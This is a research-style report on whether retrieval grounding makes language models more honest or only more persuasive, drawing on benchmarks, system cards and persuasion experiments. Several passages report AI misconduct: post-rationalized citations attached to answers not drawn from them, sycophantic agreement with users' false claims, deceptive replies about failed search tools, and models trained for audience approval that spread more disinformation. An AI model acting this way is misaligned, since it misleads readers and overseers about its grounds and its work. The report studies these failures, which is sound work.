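# Does retrieval grounding make language models more honest or just more persuasive?

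## What retrieval grounding is, and what honesty and persuasion mean here

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and many facts can then be recovered from the model's weights, its internal numbers. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can answer from training alone, without being given any documents. It doesn't cover events after the training data ends, and it is limited on obscure subjects. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it may make up something that reads as smoothly as a fact, which researchers call a hallucination.

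*Retrieval grounding* is the usual remedy. A system searches for documents, gives them to the model and asks it to answer from them, usually with citations. Researchers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Whether it makes models more honest or mainly makes people readier to believe them depends on how the model produces the answer, what the answer contains and how it affects the reader. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. For example, a citation can look correct even if the model did not use the cited document to write the sentence beside it.

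### One question through the pipeline

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's search products on 11,500 queries, including "when was the first cell phone call made". (The Motorola engineer Martin Cooper made the call in New York in April 1973.) *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, a tutorial by Dong, Sharma and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, divides answering such a question into five stages: triggering, query rewriting, retrieval, post-processing and answer generation.

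Triggering is the decision whether to search. Most current models could give the date of Cooper's call from parametric knowledge, and searching takes time and costs money. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, Google's AI summaries had no sources for 56 queries, and its Gemini model's answers had none for 121. Some of those queries, such as a request for the letters of the alphabet, needed no search, while others got no useful answer.

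If the system does search, it first rewrites the question. In a conversation the user may ask only "who made it?", which a search engine can't use until the model replaces "it" with the thing the user means. The system may also turn a single question into several searches. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a conversational tab in Google's search engine, breaks a request into many related searches and writes one response from the results. For the phone call, one search might look for the date and another for the caller.

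Retrieval then produces candidate passages. Older methods score a passage by the words it shares with the query. Newer ones convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and score the pair by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|), which is high when the two texts concern similar things. But a passage that mentions the first cell phone call five times would score well for a question about when the call took place, even if it never gives the date. Dong and colleagues stress that the relevance of retrieved passages correlates only weakly with the quality of the final answer, and that informativeness matters more than similarity.

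Post-processing reorders the candidate passages and drops or shortens some. It is also meant to correct for the model's tendency to use passages in some positions more than others. A program then puts the remaining passages, usually labeled, into the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them by label.

The model then writes its answer, and no mechanism restricts it to the content of the passages. The passages are extra input that makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, while the model's weights stay the same. *In-context updating* is when a model revises its answer in response to information in its prompt, whatever the source of that information. A *knowledge conflict* arises when a supplied document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge or another document. Suppose a retrieved page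 dates the first cell phone call to 1983, the year commercial cellular service opened in the United States, but the model learned the correct date, 1973, in training. The model may give either date, or both with an explanation, and the instruction to "answer from the documents" pushes it towards 1983.

Some models cite a passage by writing its label as they generate the answer, while other systems use a separate step to find a matching source after the sentence is written. Software can then turn the label into a link and guarantee that it leads to a page the search returned, but not that the page supports the sentence. Some answers have no citations at all. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and again in 2025, and found references in only 50% of the AI answers about Covid, compared with 92% of those on other subjects.

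### Four settings in which people meet it

The simplest setting is a fixed document store. A company or hospital loads its manuals, policies or records, and the model searches only those. Somebody chose the documents, so they are less risky as sources than the open web, but the model cannot find a good answer in them to a question they do not cover. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, a product that can connect to a company's own systems. This figure does not show how many of their employees' questions involve a document search.

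AI summaries in search engines reach far more people. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary list of results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and that AI Mode had more than 1 billion. These figures can't be added to get a total audience because Google does not disclose how much the two audiences overlap (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). By July, Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

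How often a search brings up a summary depends on the search. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries in December 2025. The rate was 94.6% for complex questions from a Reddit forum and 17.4% for keyword searches for retail products. Phrasing also affected the rate. Questions such as the one about the cell phone call brought up a summary 86.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% when the same questions were cut down to keywords. Aral and colleagues, using different queries, put the American rate at 67% in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of countries where summaries appeared rose from 7 to 229. Because they repeated identical queries, the growth reflects Google's choices or its technology, not a change in what people ask.

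A person has to choose to open a chatbot, but an AI Overview appears by default, even to someone who may only have wanted a list of links. This difference matters for persuasion. AI Overviews also appear on contested subjects, and Grossman and colleagues found one on 93.8% of political queries.

Web-searching chatbots are the third setting. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026 and Google reported more than 1 billion monthly users of its Gemini app, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes also cites a February survey by the Pew Research Center in which 49% of American adults had used an AI chatbot and 24% used one daily. Many of those conversations involve no search. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) gives the closest available figure for those that do. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's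 volume, counting each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. The figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* in the Free Press Journal.

Deep-research agents such as OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Claude Research take this process furthest. An ordinary chatbot may search once and answer, but these agents plan an investigation, search, read, search again based on what they found, and write a long report with citations. Dong and colleagues describe runs lasting minutes to hours. None of the usage counts above lists such runs separately. Their length adds a risk, because an early misreading can shape every later search, and the finished report may cite dozens of pages that few readers will open.

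A result about one of these products may not hold for another, even within one company, because their answers can draw on mostly different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages that Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned for the same queries. They measured overlap using Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, or roughly three shared pages for lists of about nine pages each. Between AI Overviews and Gemini it was 0.11, or roughly two shared pages.

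### Accuracy and honesty

An answer is accurate if what it states is true. Honesty is harder to define for a machine, because people usually call someone dishonest only if they intend to deceive, and whether a language model intends anything has long been disputed. This report uses a narrower standard, by which an answer is honest to the extent that it correctly represents its grounds and its certainty, and is not slanted to please the person asking.

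Whether an answer is accurate doesn't determine whether it is honest. In the earlier example, a page wrongly dates the first cell phone call to 1983. A model that answers "1983, according to this page" is wrong but not dishonest, because it has reported its source faithfully and a reader who follows the link can see where the error began. If the model instead produces 1973 from parametric knowledge and then adds a link to a page it didn't use, the date is right, but the link misleads readers, who will reasonably take the page for the basis of the answer.

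Researchers can test an answer's honesty in this sense through its citations, its stated confidence and its resistance to flattery.

*Citation support* is whether the cited page states or entails the claim it accompanies, which anyone can check by reading the two side by side. *Citation faithfulness* is whether the cited document actually influenced the claim. Testing this requires experimenting on the model, for instance by changing or removing the document and seeing whether the answer changes. In *post-rationalization*, the model writes a claim from parametric knowledge and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. The cited page can fully support the claim even though it had no influence on it.

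The opposite failure also occurs. Aral and colleagues recount that Google's AI search told users that studies had found higher risks of infection and haemorrhage in women who had had an abortion, when the study it referred to had found those risks in women who had opted against one. The study very probably influenced the answer but did not support it. Auditors have measured many times how often citations lack support, and the rates vary a good deal by system and subject.

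*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If it gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and seventy are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Retrieval could make a model more accurate but worse calibrated if the retrieved documents raised its stated confidence more than its accuracy.

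*Factual sycophancy* is endorsing a user's false belief on a question the model would otherwise answer correctly. For example, a model answers "1973" when asked neutrally, but agrees when the user says, "I'm pretty sure it was 1983, wasn't it?" A test needs both the neutral and the leading question to distinguish sycophancy from ignorance. Retrieved documents might give the model better evidence than the user's opinion. But the user's remark is also in the prompt, so a model that readily updates on text in its prompt may adopt the user's false claim instead.

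### Persuasion, and a way to count its cost

Persuasion here means a change in a reader's trust or belief, whether or not the claim is true. It can be a good outcome, as when a grounded answer convinces a sceptical reader of the correct date.

*Overtrust* is believing an answer more than its accuracy or evidence warrants. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a reader who accepts everything or rejects everything fails at it. Citations could help by giving readers something to check. They could also go unchecked, and Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which citations raised trust even when the links were wrong.

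One piece of arithmetic ties the model's side of the question to the reader's:

false beliefs passed on = error rate × share of wrong answers that readers accept

All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Situation | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers accepted | False beliefs per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Search, acceptance rises somewhat | 10 | 60% | 6 |
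| Search, break-even | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Search, acceptance rises steeply | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Search halves the errors in every case, but readers in the last row still end up with more false beliefs than they had without it. The break-even acceptance share is the old share multiplied by the ratio of the old error rate to the new one: 40% × 20/10 = 80%. The harm from greater trust is limited because acceptance cannot exceed 100%. If search brought errors below 8 per 100 in this example, readers would end up with fewer false beliefs than without search, even if they accepted every error.

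The second factor is the share of *wrong* answers that readers accept, which can rise even if their general trust doesn't change. Search may well remove the errors that are easiest to spot, such as naming a former officeholder as the current one, and leave the ones that come with a plausible source. A survey question about how much people trust AI search would not detect this rise.

The answer also depends on the baseline. For a chatbot, the natural baseline is the same model without search. For an AI Overview, it is the list of links the person would otherwise have read, and people form false beliefs from those too.

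The formula leaves out the right answers, and including them can change the verdict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that readers accept 60% of right answers without search and 90% with it. True beliefs then rise from 48 per 100 answers (60% of 80) to 81 (90% of 90). Combined with the false beliefs in the last row of the table, this means readers gain 33 true beliefs and one false one, and the false share of what they accept falls from about 14% to 10%. That is a great improvement if the question is the date of a phone call. It might not be if the question is the dose of a medicine, since one false belief about a dose can do more damage than many true ones repair.

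The formula also does not account for a correct answer with a citation that had nothing to do with it. The reader forms no false belief about the phone call but gets a mistaken idea of what the answer was based on, and may trust the system's next answer more as a result.

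## The case that retrieval makes models more honest

Supporters expect retrieval to make models more honest in three ways. The model can report what a retrieved document says instead of guessing, the reader can check that document, and the model can recognise when no document contains the answer and say so. Dong and colleagues call reducing hallucinations "an inherently ethics-positive objective", though they add that current techniques do not eliminate them.

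### Documents in place of guesses

The argument goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which objected that models relying only on knowledge stored in their weights are hard to update, give little insight into their predictions and may hallucinate. People can read a store of text and replace what is out of date, which they can't easily do with weights.

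The team split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One component picked passages for a question and another wrote the answer. In one version, the system gave each candidate answer the probability

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y is the answer and the sum runs over the top few passages z. An answer scores highly when the passages that look most relevant also make it likely.

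On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model answering without documents did so 36.6% of the time, although it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's answer-writing component had 400 million. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue written with retrieval and one without. They found the retrieval clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%.

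Models have since learned far more in training, so the argument is now strongest for obscure facts and recent events.

### Claims that a reader can check

Someone who gets the answer "1973" with no source must either trust it or research the question from scratch. If the answer comes with a page and a quoted line, they can check whether the line gives the date. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) based the training method in *WebGPT* on this difference. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a text-only browser for searching, following links and saving quotations, and had it write an answer from the quotations. People compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a scoring model that picked the best of up to 64 attempts.

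Nakano and colleagues argued that arbitrary claims are hard to judge because they can be technical, subjective or vague. Judging "how well a claim is supported by a set of sources" is much easier, and different judges are more likely to agree. Checking claims against sources can therefore affect training, before any reader sees the answer. If judges mark down unsupported claims, the scoring model learns to reject them.

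Menick, Trebacz and colleagues made the check easier still in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, had to back each answer with a quotation, and software ensured that the quotation matched the source exactly. Raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation.

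A supported claim can still be false, however. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. The question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On that test, 22.2% of GopherCite's answers were both true and informative, nearly the same as the 21.2% for Gopher, the model it was built from, which answered without citations. Gopher gave more true answers overall, 31.0% to GopherCite's 22.4%, because almost ten points of its score came from answers that were true but uninformative.

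WebGPT did better on the same test, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative, ahead of plain GPT-3 on both measures. Nakano and colleagues credited the search engine's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. But they also warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A reader who checks only the quoted line would not notice the misrepresentation.

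The checkability argument requires citation support but not citation faithfulness. GopherCite wrote its claim first and the quotation second, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the claim, but a reader could still compare the two. The argument also requires enough people to make that comparison for unsupported claims to be noticed.

### Declining when the evidence is missing

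When a model answers from parametric knowledge, nothing in its prompt shows that information is missing. If a hospital's model instead searches the policy store and finds nothing about a procedure, the empty result appears in the prompt, and the model can report it.

GopherCite was an early system that could decline to answer. A separate model, trained on raters' judgements, scored each answer, and the system replied "I don't know" when the score fell below a threshold. Declining the lowest-scoring third of questions raised the share of good answers among those it gave from 80% to 90% on the factual set and from 67% to 80% on the explanatory set. But Menick and colleagues had trained the answering model to always answer, so declining depended entirely on the separate model's scores. The experiment shows that developers can build a system that withholds its weakest answers, but it doesn't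 show that retrieved documents make a model admit ignorance without such a filter.

### Error rates with and without search

The clearest recent comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's published account of how it tested the model. OpenAI ran the same kinds of prompts, from the LongFact and FActScore benchmarks, with browsing on and off. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, while FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The percentages of false claims below come from two of the card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

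| Model | Prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3 | FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search reduced errors in all six comparisons. It removed about three quarters of them in biographies, which are full of dates and positions that a model may not have retained, but only about a quarter to a third in answers about concepts. This is consistent with documents helping most where the model has retained the least. But gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on every set, so the differences between the two models mattered more than search did. The grader may also have missed some errors in the browsing results, because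 it checked claims against the web and could have accepted a falsehood copied from a popular page.

Error rates were higher on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, even with search. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For o3, the rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. Human reviewers agreed with the test's automated grader on only 75% of claims.

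The evidence for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is second-hand. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing Mashable's report on OpenAI's documentation, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% and a lower rate with browsing. The lower rate is probably the 5.8% that Aigazine reports as the share of the model's responses with a major error. If so, browsing roughly halved the rate.

OpenAI's headline figures often compare one model with the next, which doesn't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2's responses contained errors 30% less often than its predecessor's in a test with a search tool enabled. The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test does not compare results with and without browsing.

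Such figures can also be unstable. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch post went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. That swing is larger than half of the reductions in the table above. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items for OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

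In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google researchers Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies on two sets of questions. The models answered 2,104 single-fact questions from what they had learned in training, and another 1,884 questions with a search engine, which was the same for every model. Most questions in the second set require several steps, such as finding the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". In the table below, the "wrong" columns are what remains after subtracting correct and declined answers.

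| Model | No search: correct | Declined | Wrong | With search: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The two halves of the table use different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of search. For the set without search, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. For the search set, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching.

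That second filter allows a rough comparison. Flash had failed all the remaining questions without search, and with search it answered 60.0% of them correctly. This overstates the benefit, because the filter also removed any question that Flash would have got right alone but wrong after reading a misleading page. Before filtering, the researchers had tested the Gemini models then available on one group of two-step questions, and accuracy rose only from 30% without search to 38% with it. Search helped in both cases, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model and the choice of questions.

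### Which of these gains are gains in honesty?

A lower error rate makes a model more accurate, but not necessarily more honest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly in a 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy the firm had recorded, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. But in 86% of the cases it did not get right, it guessed instead of declining, so it made up an answer to about 37% of all questions. Anthropic also treats honesty as more than getting facts right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists calibration and not creating false impressions among the properties the company tests.

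Defenders of retrieval can reply that a hallucination presents a guess as knowledge, so it misrepresents the model's grounds as well as the facts. Replacing it with a claim taken from a cited page corrects both. This argument holds if the model really took the claim from the page, but none of the error rates above can rule out post-rationalization, in which the model settles on a claim first and then cites a page that fits it.

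The FACTS results show how often models declined to answer, which comes closer to measuring honesty. When Claude 4.5 Opus failed to give a correct answer, it declined 20% of the time without search and 63% of the time with it. This share was higher with search for all but one of the 15 models, GPT-5 mini. The increase is what we would expect if retrieval makes models more honest, but the questions asked with and without search were different, which could explain some or all of it.

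OpenAI has tested honesty about search more directly. For the GPT-5 card, it disabled tools such as the browser or made them return error codes, then measured how often the model's response was deceptive. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for admitting that it could not complete a task. A similar test for the Astra card measured how often a model failed to acknowledge that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Access to a search tool did not make o3 honest about whether the tool had worked, and OpenAI's training is the most likely reason gpt-5-thinking did better.

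### What the view predicts

On this view, retrieval should lower both factors in the formula for false beliefs passed on, because models should give fewer wrong answers and readers should accept a smaller share of them. The accuracy results are evidence only about the error rate.

The view that retrieval makes models more honest predicts that most cited pages support the sentences they accompany and that changing a retrieved document changes the answer. If models often answer from memory and then find sources to cite (post-rationalization), readers could still check the answers against those sources, but the claim that documents replace guesses would be weaker. The view also predicts that models state less confidence when the retrieved pages are irrelevant or contradict each other. If any retrieved text makes a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer, the view is wrong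 about calibration.

Retrieval should make a model less sycophantic. If a user insists that a date is 1983, the model should be less likely to agree when it has retrieved a page that gives 1973 than when it relies only on what it learned in training. Readers do not need to open every link, but they should reject answers with bad citations more often than answers with good ones. If they trust both equally, being able to check a claim does little to protect them from error.

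## The case that retrieval mainly makes models more persuasive

Sceptics can accept that search reduces errors. But false beliefs also depend on the share of wrong answers that readers accept, and sceptics worry that retrieval raises that share. Retrieval adds citations and specific detail to an answer, and they argue that people prefer answers with these features without checking them. If they are right, training models on people's preferences will produce answers that look well sourced, whether or not they are.

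### Rewarding the look of sourcing

Developers often train chatbots with a scoring model like WebGPT's, which learns from human or AI judges' choices between pairs of answers. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

Suppose the judges like citations but rarely open them. An irrelevant citation takes almost no effort to produce, while a supporting one requires the system to find a page that states the claim. If judges reward the two equally, training will not favour the supporting one. Competition between products has a similar effect, since a company will tend to keep whichever version its users prefer, and neither effect requires any intent to mislead.

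*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that people do reward irrelevant citations. The team ran a public website where visitors typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed search models side by side, and could vote for one. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in the spring of 2025. Only about a fifth of the requests were for a single fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or troubleshooting.

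To work out which features of an answer went with winning, the team used Bradley–Terry regression, a method for ranking competitors from the results of head-to-head matches. It gives each model a strength, s, and adds a term for the feature of interest:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here d is the normalised difference between the two answers in that feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how much this difference shifts the vote after allowing for how good the two models are overall. If β is zero, the feature has no effect on the vote.

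Answers with more citations tended to win (β = 0.209). To check the quality of the citations, the team downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had a Gemini model label each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on supporting citations would win 57.1% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an answer one unit ahead on irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

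If voters had been checking the citations, irrelevant ones should have cost votes. When the researchers read the citations, though, they found not only invented connections and loosely related pages but also claims that differed only subtly from the source. A voter would have noticed those only by opening the page and reading it closely.

Length may explain this correlation, because voters liked longer answers (β = 0.334), and longer answers make more claims and so tend to carry more citations of every kind. The votes also measure which answer people preferred, not which one they believed. Still, given these numbers, it seems unlikely that most voters were comparing claims with sources.

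The votes also didn't track accuracy closely. Miroyan and colleagues ran ten of the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates on the site ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2% of the questions right and won 29.3% of its matches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6% right and won 66.7%. Much of that gap may be deserved, since most visitors wanted more than a short fact. But a company could have climbed the rankings a long way without making its model any more accurate on such questions.

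One experiment by the same team supports search for reasons unrelated to how citations look. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search, in the Text Arena, a companion site where people don't expect a model to have web access. They turned off inline citations so that these could not sway the vote. Over 544 matches, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. The overall difference was not significant, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on factual lookups. In the Search Arena, the version without search faced the site's search models and lost 126 matches to 90, with 99 ties.

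So people value something in the content of grounded answers, even when the citations are hidden. Miroyan and colleagues suggest it is precision, meaning exact dates, figures and names. Their check of this was inconclusive. In the Text Arena, 54% of the search version's factual answers had such details, compared with 41% of the other version's, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Judges who can open the sources, and judges who can't

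Expert judges seem to behave differently from the public. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. Both answers drew on the same retrieved papers, which the judges could access. After controlling for length and content, having one standard deviation more citations than the other answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Drawing on a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second set of only 169 comparisons, mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list lowered its chance of winning by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

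This is the opposite of the Search Arena result on citation counts. The results may differ because the judges were experts, scientific questions are different, or Hou and colleagues controlled for length. Whatever the reason, a developer who trained a model on these experts' choices would not reward padding.

But experts are expensive, so developers often use language models as judges instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four such models, none of which could open the cited papers. In the smaller set, the models did not penalize mismatched citations to a comparable degree. The researchers then tampered with one answer's reference list in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years cut a judge's preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Rearranging the links so that titles led to other papers' pages cut it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points,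 and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

Training a chatbot on those verdicts would strongly reward tidy references but do little to reward correct links. The chatbot would not necessarily cite more, because Skywork, the only judge built specifically for scoring answers, penalized extra citations even more than the experts did.

Neither team trained a search model on the choices it studied, so it is still an inference that products behave in the ways judges reward. The closest test is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers had told the models to stay truthful and grounded.

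Writing advertisements is very different from answering questions, and real developers train for more than popularity. OpenAI, for example, rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete a task. The selection argument therefore shows that developers face a pressure, and how far they resist it will vary by product.

### Detail persuades, whether or not it is true

The other mechanism needs no training at all. Search can fill an answer with facts and figures, and people find facts and figures convincing.

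*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on this. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults, most of whom chatted with one of 19 models told to argue for a particular political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned each model to one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

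Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The researchers then had a GPT-4o model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, but the share was lower under the facts-and-evidence approach, which focused most on giving information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were rated accurate under the other approaches and 62% under this one. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

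Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also ran what was in effect a small test, on real people, of selecting replies for persuasiveness. They trained a scoring model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, an openly available model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest score. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The drop in accuracy was a side effect of choosing replies for their effect on the reader.

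False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. A model may instead make false claims because it has to produce many claims and cannot recall enough true ones. If so, this is partly an argument *for* retrieval, because a search could supply enough true claims.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had researched the topics in advance. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable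 claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached.

The cap changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Other results suggest that the number of claims did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. If readers had credited only true statements, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Readers' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" also had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

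Neither study compared models with and without retrieval. Both teams used web search to check claims afterwards. The experiments therefore cannot show whether retrieval makes a model's answers more persuasive, denser with facts, or more or less accurate. They do show that readers are swayed by the number of facts in an answer and mostly can't tell which ones are wrong.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to search. The researchers had told the models to persuade people on political questions, where a reader often has no firm answer to fall back on. In the 2025 study, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one, and an AI Overview is much closer to the message than to a chat. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points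 to 1.9.

Models may also use persuasive techniques without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was the appeal to logic, but it appeared in 82% of replies to questions from a forum for simple explanations, so the label seems to cover a lot of ordinary explanation. Because the users were also simulated, the study could not show whether the replies would persuade real people.

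People do better when a question has a right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a two-option quiz. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The table gives the share of questions on which people chose the answer their partner pushed.

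| Partner | Pushing the right answer | Pushing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People resisted Claude's wrong answers more than half the time, much better than in the political experiments, and they became less willing to follow Claude as the quiz went on. But they still chose wrongly 45.7% of the time, which is high for people with money at stake, even though some would have chosen wrongly without any help. They weren't allowed to look anything up, so the quiz measured how people do without the check that citations are meant to provide.

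Sceptics argue that retrieval gives models more to cite and more to state, that readers reward both, and that training then strengthens whatever readers reward. Each step has some evidence, but no single experiment discussed here tests the whole sequence from retrieval to a reader's false belief.

### The intermediate position

A third view is that retrieval helps or harms depending on the quality of what the search finds and on who reads the answer. A model that readily revises its answer to fit the text in its prompt will repeat claims from an unreliable page as faithfully as those from a reliable one.

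Some invented numbers show how this could work. In the earlier example, a model without search gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and leaves readers with 8 false beliefs. Suppose the same readers use the same model with search, and citations raise the acceptance of wrong answers to 70% wherever they appear. A hospital's carefully kept document store might cut the wrong answers to 5, leaving 3.5 false beliefs, fewer than without search. A web search on a subject full of poor pages might cut the wrong answers only to 15, leaving 10.5 false beliefs, more than without search.

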